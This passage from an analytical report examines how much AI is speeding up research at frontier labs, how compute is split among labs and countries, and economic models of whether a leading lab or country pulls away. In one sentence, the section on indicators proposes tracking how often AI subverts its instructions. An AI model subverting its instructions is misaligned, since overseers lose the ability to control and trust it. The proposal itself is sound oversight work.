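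Efficiency was the more limiting factor in 80% of his simulations. None of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. The simulations leave out the compute needed for experiments and training, so the overall share with an explosion, 49%, should be lower if either is a serious bottleneck.

### What a compute bottleneck does to a lead

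The more that experiments limit research, the less a leader gains from having better AI. Suppose the leader has 100 units of AI labour and one unit of compute for experiments, while the follower has ten units of labour and two of compute. At σ = 0.7, the follower does slightly more research, 3.9 units against 3.7. At σ = 1, the leader does more than twice as much, 10 units against 4.5. So when experiments strongly limit research, the lab with the most compute can keep its advantage even if a rival has the best model, and a follower with more compute can eventually overtake the leader.

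Compute and good models tend to go together over time, because a lab with a better model can earn more and rent more chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that this economic feedback already operates within individual companies. It widens a lead more slowly than self-improving software would, but it can work even if σ is well below 1.

No American lab is far ahead of the others in compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each lab was using in December 2025, in H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same computing power).

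| Lab | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic. But OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and at that pace a 1.5-fold lead is only a little over three months of growth. A lab's research capacity also depends on how it divides its compute. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and the rest for serving customers. Anthropic could have matched the amount OpenAI spent on research and training by devoting 73% of its own smaller total to them.

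A lab can also rent compute from a competitor. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all of SpaceXAI's first large data centre, which has about 276,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Many more chips are outside the top labs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than four million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that the parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta's lab owned about a third of the world's total, much of it for other purposes. According to Epoch AI, several companies have held the record for the largest single site, and the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. An American follower with enough money can therefore probably avoid falling far behind in compute.

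Chinese labs face a much bigger shortage of compute. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. In AI 2027, DeepCent alone has about 10% of the world's AI compute, so a real Chinese lab would need almost all of the country's chips to match that share. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). That median is roughly a third of China's total, which implies that the country had about two million H100-equivalents, not much more than OpenAI alone was using.

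Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Colossus 2*.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents, August 2026 | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power for computing | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
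| Projected H100-equivalents | 141,000 in early 2028 | 1,824,000 in early 2027 |

Horinger needs about two and a half times as much power and money per unit of compute as Colossus 2. Its present size would have set the world record in August 2024, so it is two years behind in size.

China's domestic chip production is unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 without foreign memory chips. It estimates that by then Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly, and will get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte.

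The shortage matters even if AI researchers can substitute well for experiments, because both need the same chips. A Chinese lab that stole the leader's best model could run fewer copies of it than the leader could. American export policy could change this quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so these exports would more than double China's stock of roughly two million H100-equivalents.

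## How much does AI speed up research at the leading labs now?

Discussions of AI's effect on research often mix up four quantities: the share of code that AI writes, the time it saves on a task, a researcher's total output, and the lab's rate of software progress. The progress multiplier is based only on the last of these. AI can write nearly all of a lab's code while barely speeding up its software progress.

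Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, with 16 spent on coding and 24 on everything else, such as planning experiments, reading results and meetings. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the researcher still has to explain what the code should do and check it, so coding takes eight hours instead of 16. The same work now takes 32 hours, so the researcher gets 40/32, or 1.25, times as much done in a 40-hour week. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally (the σ = 1 case) and compute stays the same, research goes √1.25, or about 1.12, times as fast.

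| Quantity | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | 90% |
| Speed of coding | 2 times |
| Researcher's total output | 1.25 times |
| Lab's software progress | 1.12 times |

Even if coding took no time, researchers' output would rise only 1.67-fold and the pace of progress 1.3-fold. To double that pace with fixed compute, researchers would have to get four times as much done.

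The share of code written by AI is an especially poor guide to how much AI speeds up research, because AI makes it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered to write before. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90% of the code.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures

At Anthropic, measures closer to actual AI progress show smaller gains. In Anthropic's account of its own research, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which they say almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with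 Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

These figures come from different months but are reasonably consistent. In the σ = 1 formula, quadrupling output with unchanged compute doubles progress. Anthropic expects the true gain in output in March was somewhat less than fourfold.

The poll asked about projects that staff would have worked on anyway, which avoids counting extra low-value work. Anthropic describes the method in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, its report on the model's abilities and risks. An earlier system card gave a median of 2 and a mean above 3 for heavy users.

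Anthropic has also tested Claude on separate parts of research, including speeding up the code that trains a small model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so real training runs won't speed up 52-fold.

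In another project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

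Anthropic's evidence on judgement is weaker. The company took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked Claude what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the model's suggestion better only about 20% of the time. Claude may therefore be useful for catching mistakes without yet being a better guide overall.

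OpenAI measures how much its researchers use AI more than how much the AI adds to their output. By mid-August 2026, its AI agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, and they had overtaken human labour only in June. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth each used more than $7,000. That is a lot of compute to take away from other uses, so OpenAI presumably finds the agents valuable.

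But a day of an agent's work isn't equivalent to a day of a researcher's. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Each researcher was running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the lab's compute had also grown, so the increase can't all be credited to AI. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these figures suggest.

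### Why researchers' own estimates can mislead

In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR decided at random whether the developers could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards thought it had cut it by about 20%.

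That result comes from tools that are now long out of date. In a follow-up with newer tools, developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, although the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less. Many developers kept some tasks out of the experiment because they were unwilling to do them without AI, so the estimates probably miss some of the largest gains. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists this work among its efforts to better assess research acceleration.

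The 2025 trial still matters because it showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey offered little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the small sample, the survey's framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. The March poll had a larger sample, but it still relied on people imagining how they would work without tools they now use every day.

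### TasteVal: can AI choose better experiments?

Faster coding matters less when compute for experiments is scarce, so a lot depends on whether AI can choose better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of this skill. It comes from P-Zero Research, whose early results had already led Lifland to revise his forecast. The test divides the work between two agents. A "Researcher", which is the model under test or a human expert, describes each experiment and interprets the result. A "Coder", always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so differences in coding ability shouldn't affect the test's results much.

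The eight tasks include choosing training data, pretraining language models and modelling human preferences. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip and 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that models can't train on them, but they published one they had decided not to use. That task is to pick the best 500 million tokens (roughly, word fragments) of training text from about five billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages.

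The researchers recruited 24 experts, many from leading labs and universities, and compared each model with the best human attempt at each task. Before starting, the experts spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field, and they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 20 hours, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

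| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | – |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.7 | 0.8 to 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3 | 1.15 to 4.37 |

Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of an expert's run. Since December 2025 the best models' multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any one model's score, because results vary enormously between tasks.

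Their other measure compares the models' final scores with the experts', regardless of how quickly they got there. It has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. The two measures probably differ because improvements become harder to find towards the end of an attempt, so a slightly better approach can reach the expert's final score many hours sooner. AI's ability to save experimental compute has therefore improved much faster than its ability to reach better results. A lab benefits from both, but the three-month doubling alone exaggerates the progress.

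If AI chose all of a lab's experiments and kept the same advantage at full scale, experimental compute would be 2.3 times as productive. If labour and compute are equally important, research would then go about 1.5 times as fast. Current multipliers probably include little of that gain, because people at the labs still set research priorities.

### What TasteVal leaves out

TasteVal gives every researcher a problem, so it doesn't test whether AI can decide which problems are worth solving. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI research proposals with what people went on to publish in four areas, and finds that AI falls well short of human research communities. The AI agents were better at finding the directions a field would take than at turning them into concrete approaches. But the comparison scores proposals by how well they match human choices, so a model with better ideas than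 the field would also score badly.

Anthropic has a similar problem with its TASTE benchmark, in which models choose between two proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers only 77% of the time, so the right answer is often unclear.

TasteVal's tasks are also tidier than frontier research, since they run on a single chip and can be scored quickly and reliably. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, so that models had to build their own measure of success, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts in the comparison had the scoring method, so 0.54 is a lower bound on how the model would compare with experts who also lacked it. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop.

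Models made some mistakes that good experimenters avoid. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for chance variation. No AI submission in a sample of 540 contained a truly new component, but neither did any of the human submissions. On problems of this size, good research seems to mostly combine known methods well. That is encouraging for automation, but it is little evidence of how AI would do when a lab needs a new idea.

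Correcting some of the omissions would favour AI. For example, giving models the same budget as the experts would let them think for longer or try more approaches. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think more between experiments, its multiplier rose about 1.4-fold and its cost rose 53%, although the increase in the multiplier could be due to chance.

They also put their trend into two forecasts. In the AI Futures Model, using Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings, the chance that better taste alone could sustain an acceleration rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The weakest point is the assumption that the skills TasteVal doesn't measure improve equally fast.

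The other forecast uses Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining progress. If AI did all the research, better experiment choices would meet this condition over most of their range of assumptions. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, the condition would fail whenever experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. Published estimates suggest that labs were close to those proportions in 2024, so TasteVal doesn't show that the feedback is already strong enough to sustain progress.

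### Indicators that would help

Outsiders see little of what happens inside the labs. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) called an October report "a rare look" at the labs' efforts to build self-improving AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes indicators that companies, governments and outside researchers could track regularly.

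Proposed measures of AI's effect on research include tests of AI's research skills, randomised comparisons of people and AI, staff surveys and records of how researchers spend their time. Labs could also report how many researchers they have, how they divide their compute, and how much of their research budget goes to capital rather than people. To see whether people still understand and control the research, labs could track which high-stakes decisions involve AI, what permissions it has, how often it subverts its instructions, and how many errors human reviewers miss.

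No single indicator is enough. The capital share, for example, should rise as AI replaces researchers, but in Whitfill and Wu's data it was already rising before AI did much research. Time records and randomised comparisons would be more useful for estimating the multiplier. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring the pace of progress directly by tracking how much compute a lab needs to reach a fixed training loss.

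Better data would still leave room for disagreement about what comes next. At the CSET workshop, Toner and colleagues found that participants had different pictures of automation in mind:

- AI takes over more and more of the work, and each improvement speeds up the next until progress explodes.
- AI takes over more and more of the work, but the improvements become too small to sustain the acceleration, and capabilities level off early.
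- Some tasks resist automation, and they limit the pace of everything else.
- Progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so research may go very fast with people still at its centre.

A multiplier of about 2 and Anthropic's bottleneck in code review are both compatible with all four. Code review could be seen as the next task for AI to take over by someone who expects an explosion, or as the first of many limits by someone who expects a plateau.

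Participants also disagreed about whether AI that automates AI research would be good at much else. Some thought its skills would transfer almost automatically. Others expected labs to need large amounts of data from each new field, or slow real-world trial and error.

Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments, then to generating ideas and finally to setting strategy. When they wrote, they knew of no benchmarks for generating ideas or setting strategy. TasteVal has since covered some of this, but no comparable benchmark exists for running a whole research programme.

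### Is capability rising faster than before?

Faster progress in AI capabilities doesn't prove that AI is speeding up its own development, because progress had already sped up before AI did much research. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. METR's time horizons began growing about 40% faster that October. Epoch AI notes that the speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning.

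The evidence for a further acceleration comes mainly from Anthropic. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models are too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other labs' models.

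These estimates are sensitive to where the analyst puts the break in the trend. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, it calculated a 1.9-fold acceleration if the break came at Opus 4.5 and a 4.3-fold acceleration if it came at Opus 4.6, a few months later. The estimates also depend on the choice of tests. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, while difficult mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's. Coding is more relevant to automating research, but it is also where one would expect AI to improve fastest.

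Time horizons have clearly grown faster than their old trend of doubling every seven months (3.3-fold a year). By early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the pace at about tenfold a year. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning would take up a sizeable share of compute and labs could no longer expand it so quickly. Anthropic's examples don't show a steady acceleration. Claude could do four-minute tasks in March 2024, 90-minute tasks a year later and 12-hour tasks a year after that, which is about 22-fold growth in the first year and eightfold in the second. But three models are too few to establish a trend, and METR's tests don't reliably measure horizons much longer than 16 hours.

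On balance, AI capability is rising faster than it did before 2024, and at Anthropic the pace has probably picked up again since late 2025. This second acceleration is less certain than the first, as is its size at other labs.

### The current progress multiplier

METR's figures are also the best available basis for estimating the multiplier. The table applies the conversion used earlier for METR's main estimate to the rest of METR's range. It again attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI (on a logarithmic scale) and half of normal progress to software.

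| Anthropic's pace, relative to its earlier trend | Speedup of all progress due to AI | Implied progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's plausible range) | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 (including all developers' models) | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 2 (METR's main estimate) | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 3 (high end of METR's plausible range) | 2.4 | 3.8 |

If software provides three-fifths of progress instead of half, the main estimate falls from 2.4 to about 2.2. The 80% share is also disputed. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. But that doesn't fully answer Tadepalli, who suspects that growth in compute for experiments contributed to it.

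Anthropic's estimates are close to METR's. In August it said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic reportedly thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

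This evidence supports a progress multiplier of roughly 1.5 to 3 at Anthropic in late 2026, most likely a little above 2. A similar figure is plausible at OpenAI because it uses agents heavily, but the company has published nothing that would allow a comparable estimate. Even the top of this range is well below the multiplier of 5 that AI 2027 assigns to a superhuman coder.

According to a summary by the non-profit Globaia, METR found that AI mostly assists researchers and can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

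The multiplier may already be higher than these estimates, because a model's scores reflect research done in the months before it was trained. But most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and AI may be improving more slowly at the less well-defined work that a lab also needs.

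## Under what conditions does the gap between leader and follower grow?

A leader whose research runs twice as fast pulls away only if its followers can't learn enough from it to keep up. The example of two isolated labs left out that learning, but two formal models from 2026 include it. One covers the incomes of whole economies over 20 years, and the other covers frontier AI over about 18 months. Both results depend heavily on how fast knowledge spreads from leader to follower, which nobody has measured well.

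### RAND's model of two economies

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026), an economist at the research organisation RAND, models a leading economy and a following one to find when an early lead in artificial general intelligence would last. The model assumes that AI can do any work that people do. It tracks the gaps in technology (X), in how widely each economy deploys AI (Z), and in hardware (H). Each gap is the logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means equality and 0.69 means a twofold lead.

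dX/dt = φ + λx·X + β·min(Z, H)

dZ/dt = ξ + ρ·X + λz·Z − τ·max(Z − H, 0)

dH/dt = ψ + λh·H + μ·Y

Y is the gap in income per person, also expressed as a logarithm. When investment responds quickly and hardware is plentiful, Y equals X + Z. The min and max are there because an economy can't run more AI than its hardware allows. If the deployment gap outgrows the hardware gap, the leader learns only from the deployment that its hardware can support, and further deployment slows.

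| Term | Meaning | Range (per year) | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth: negative if the follower catches up, positive if better AI speeds up AI progress | −0.30 to 0.50 | Studies of how fast research loses value (lower end); assumptions about automated research (upper end) |
| λz | Rate at which the deployment gap closes | −0.36 to −0.09 | Adoption of smartphones |
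| λh | Rate at which the hardware gap closes | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time needed to build chip factories and data centres |
| β | Learning from deployment, which improves technology | 0 to 1 | Judgement |
| ρ | Better technology leading to wider deployment | 0 to 1 | Judgement |
| μ | Extra income that goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | Cloud spending in 2025 (lower end); wartime mobilisation (upper end) |
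| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage slows deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 | Judgement |
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary head starts in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 | Judgement |

Sytsma is frank about the weakest of these, writing that the effects behind β and ρ "remain entirely without empirical precedent".

### When two closing gaps still widen

Suppose hardware is plentiful, the head starts have faded, and diffusion would shrink each of the remaining gaps, in technology and in deployment, if the other gap had no effect on it (λx and λz are negative). The gaps can still grow, because each widens the other. Wider deployment gives the leader more experience to learn from, and better technology gives it more uses for AI.

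To see when this happens, hold the deployment gap at 1. The technology gap then settles where learning exactly offsets diffusion, at β divided by the size of λx. A technology gap that large can in turn support a deployment gap of

βρ/(λxλz).

The leader pulls away when βρ exceeds λxλz, because the loop then returns a larger gap than it started with and both gaps grow. When βρ is less than λxλz, both gaps shrink.

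For example, suppose λx is −0.14 and λz is −0.2, so their product is 0.028. This value of λx would halve the technology gap every five years if nothing else affected it. If β is 0.2, a deployment gap of 1 sustains a technology gap of 0.2/0.14, or 1.43.

| | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| βρ (threshold 0.028) | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Deployment gap that the loop returns | 0.71 | 1.43 |
| Long-run growth of the gaps per year | −2.5% | +3.2% |
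| Result | Halve every 27 years | Double every 21.5 years |

Each growth rate g is the larger root of (g − λx)(g − λz) = βρ. At these rates, crossing the threshold has a gradual effect. Because the gaps are logarithms, doubling one turns a twofold lead into a fourfold lead, which here takes more than two decades. With only a few years of data, a policymaker would struggle to tell these two cases apart.

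If λx is positive, the gap grows whatever the values of β and ρ, because a technology lead is enough on its own to widen it. At λx = 0.5, the logarithmic gap doubles at least every 17 months.

Hardware can create another loop when chips limit deployment, because a richer leader can buy more chips, deploy more AI, learn more from it and become richer still. With fast investment, this loop sustains itself when βμ exceeds λx(λh + μ). If λx is −0.14 and λh is −0.2, μ has to reach about 0.025 for even the highest β in Sytsma's range to be enough. That means spending roughly 2.5% of GDP on AI hardware. Spending on global cloud infrastructure was a few tenths of a percent of GDP in 2025. If spending on AI hardware reached wartime levels of 10% of GDP, a β of 0.14 would be enough.

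### How often the leader pulls away

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges above. The scenarios varied the length of the head start (3, 6, 12 or 24 months) and whether investment responded quickly or slowly. After 20 years, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the scenario. If the two start with equal incomes, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to open a gap that large. Incomes converged in 20% to 24% of runs and diverged more slowly in the rest.

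The length of the head start had almost no effect on how often the economies converged, because in the model's equations doubling every initial gap doubles every later one without changing whether the gap grows or shrinks. But a longer head start made extreme results more common. With fast investment, 46% of runs reached a 100-fold gap after a three-month head start, and 62% did after a two-year one. In this model, whether a lead of any size grows or fades depends on the strength of the feedback, and strong enough feedback can make even a very small lead decisive.

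Almost all of the 100-fold gaps came from self-reinforcing AI progress.

| Route to a 100-fold income gap | Runs |
|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing AI progress (λx above 0) | 1,942 |
| Income reinvested in hardware | 80 |
| Deployment and technology feeding each other | 2 |

The last route is rare because hardware usually limits growing deployment, and the hardware loop then takes over. Sytsma's shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives median times of about 10 years for the first route and 14.5 years for the other two together. A few of the fastest runs took only three years.

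The headline share of 39% to 62% is weak evidence of how likely such a gap is, because it depends on the range Sytsma chose for λx. He drew λx evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs assumed a positive value, meaning that progress was self-reinforcing. Roughly 78% of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 5% to 6% of the runs with a negative λx. Someone who gave self-reinforcing progress only a 10% chance would get an overall figure of about 13% from the same simulations.

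The upper limit of 0.50 is also questionable. Sytsma starts from Forethought's estimate that automated research could make software progress about four times as fast. Software had been improving roughly fourfold a year, or 1.4 on the logarithmic scale, so a leader moving four times as fast would gain an extra 4.2 a year. Sytsma assumes that half of this counts towards technology in general and that a quarter of the advantage survives diffusion, which gives about 0.5. There is little evidence for either assumption, though the first is consistent with estimates of how much AI progress comes from algorithms.

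The model also uses this number incorrectly. The calculation shows how fast the gap widens, but λx multiplies the existing gap. The two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. With a smaller lead, λx = 0.5 understates the initial effect, and with a larger one it makes the gap grow ever faster. Correcting this wouldn't make the scenario harmless, because a steady gain of 0.5 a year would still make the leader's technology 100 times as good as the follower's in about nine years.

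### When the follower can still respond

Sytsma also tested ways the follower could respond once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains, which slows its research and deployment. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other markets through standards, procurement rules and limits on access to platforms. The table shows how often each prevented a 100-fold gap within the 20 years.

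| Response | With self-reinforcing AI progress | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Medium containment | 1% | 15% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Denial works against the slower routes because it weakens several parts of the loop at once. It usually doesn't stop self-reinforcing progress, because it makes λx somewhat smaller but usually leaves it positive. Where strong denial failed to prevent the gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-reinforcing progress and 6.9 years without it. The right-hand column comes from only about 80 runs.

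Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This holds best when progress is self-reinforcing, in which case strong denial succeeded about a quarter of the time if it began early. Without self-reinforcing progress, strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points. The test also assumes the follower controls something the leader needs. At present, mainly the leader can practise denial, through American export controls on chips.

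### Gan's model: own research plus imitation

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) separates the follower's learning from the leader's self-improvement, whereas the RAND model combines them in λx. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wanted to know how long a country would have to respond if its rival secretly broke an agreement to pause AI development. That depends on how quickly a follower can catch up with a leader that has stopped.

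The capability scale runs from 0, where AI fully automates coding, to 1, where it surpasses top human experts in every field. Call the leader's level F and the follower's B, and measure t in months. At full speed in Gan's calibration, the two levels follow

dF/dt = 0.0123 · 2^(t/12) · 10^F

dB/dt = 0.0016 · 2^(t/12) · 10^B + 0.106(F − B).

The factor 2^(t/12) doubles research capacity every year, because compute doubles every six months and it takes four times the compute to do research twice as fast. The factor 10^F makes research ten times as productive at the top of the scale as at the bottom. The follower's own research works the same way but runs at only 13% of the leader's pace at the same capability and date. The last term is diffusion, which closes 10.6% of the gap each month and stops if the follower overtakes.

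Solving the leader's equation gives

F = −log₁₀[1 − 0.492(2^(t/12) − 1)],

which reaches 1 after 18 months. From this formula one can work out what a lag of exactly six months is worth at each point.

| Months since the leader automated coding | Leader's level | Gap if the follower is six months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.058 |
| 6 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| 12 | 0.294 | 0.195 |
| 18 | 1.000 | 0.706 |

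The follower stays six months behind, but the gap in capability grows from about 0.06 of the scale to 0.7. Both sides start with AI close to the level that automates coding. By the end, the leader's AI beats the best human experts, while the follower's is less than a third of the way there.

### Why catching up takes longer than the lag

In Gan's calibration, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. If the leader stopped making progress, the follower would need 12 months to catch up.

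The difference arises because a follower that depends on imitation runs out of things to imitate. Suppose its own research adds a fixed amount a each month and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap G. Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks by a + δG a month, and it reaches zero after

ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months.

At first, most of the follower's progress comes from diffusion (the δG term), but this contribution shrinks as the gap closes, and the follower has to close the rest of the gap with its own slow research. If diffusion initially contributes about four times as much as the follower's own research, catching up takes about twice as long as the lag. Without diffusion, and with research at a constant speed, the catch-up time would equal the lag.

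A follower with as much research compute as the leader would threaten the lead much more. Gan calculates that if the leader halted, such a follower could catch up in 4.4 months, even if it started six months behind and gained nothing from diffusion. It would need less than six months because compute has grown since the leader made the same progress. With half the leader's compute, it would need exactly six months.

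Growing compute also shortens the catch-up time if both countries pause. If the follower secretly resumed at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. If it resumed after complying for one year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. The capability gap would stay the same throughout the pause, so it is a poor measure of how secure the leader's position is.

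### What diffusion can and can't do

If the leader moves at a constant speed v and the follower's own research moves at speed a, the gap G changes by v − a − δG each month and levels off at (v − a)/δ. At the leader's initial speed in Gan's calibration, it would level off at about 0.10 of the capability scale, just under twice the starting gap. The follower never overtakes the leader if v is at least as large as a. The follower's own research is so slow in the calibration that the leader could stay ahead by using only about 0.9% of its compute for research, compared with 50% at full speed.

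If the leader keeps accelerating, the gap keeps growing. The leader's speed rises about 28-fold over the 18 months, so the follower always has more to learn than it has time to absorb. The next table shows approximate results from running Gan's equations forward with both sides at full speed, changing only the diffusion rate.

| Share of the gap that diffusion closes each month | Follower's level when the leader reaches 1 | Capability gap | Calendar lag |
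|---|---|---|---|
| 10.6% (Gan's calibration) | 0.36 | 0.64 | 5 months |
| 5.3% | 0.22 | 0.78 | 8 months |
| 0% | −0.01 | 1.01 | 19 months |

In the calibrated case, the capability gap between leader and follower grows elevenfold, even though the lag falls from six months to five and the catch-up time falls to a low of 9.9 months. With no diffusion, the follower still hasn't fully automated coding when the leader reaches the top of the scale.

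Diffusion at the calibrated rate therefore stops the lag from growing, but the gap still grows. Whether the lead is decisive depends on what the leader can do with a large advantage that lasts only about five months.

Whether the gap grows depends on how much the follower relies on the leader's methods, as well as on the rate of diffusion. A follower with about 71% of the leader's research capacity would stay exactly six months behind through its own work alone. At the start, it would have the same capability and pace as Gan's imitator. If the leader then kept all its methods secret, the independent follower would still be six months behind at the end, while the imitator would be 19 months behind.

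Which policies would widen a lead therefore depends on the kind of follower. For an imitator, Gan finds that halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while slowing the imitator's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Better security would not slow a follower that isn't copying.

### The two models' assumptions about diffusion

Gan's follower learns much faster than RAND's. It closes 10.6% of the gap each month, which would halve the gap in six and a half months if nothing else changed. Halving it would take five years with a λx of −0.14, and more than two years even with the fastest diffusion in Sytsma's range. Gan's yearly rate is 1.28, about nine times 0.14.

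That difference could change the RAND model's results considerably. In the earlier example, λz is −0.2, hardware is plentiful, and β and ρ are drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The technology and deployment gaps then reinforce each other strongly enough to grow in 87% of cases if λx is −0.14, but in only 40% if it is −1.28. This comparison is rough because the two models use different scales.

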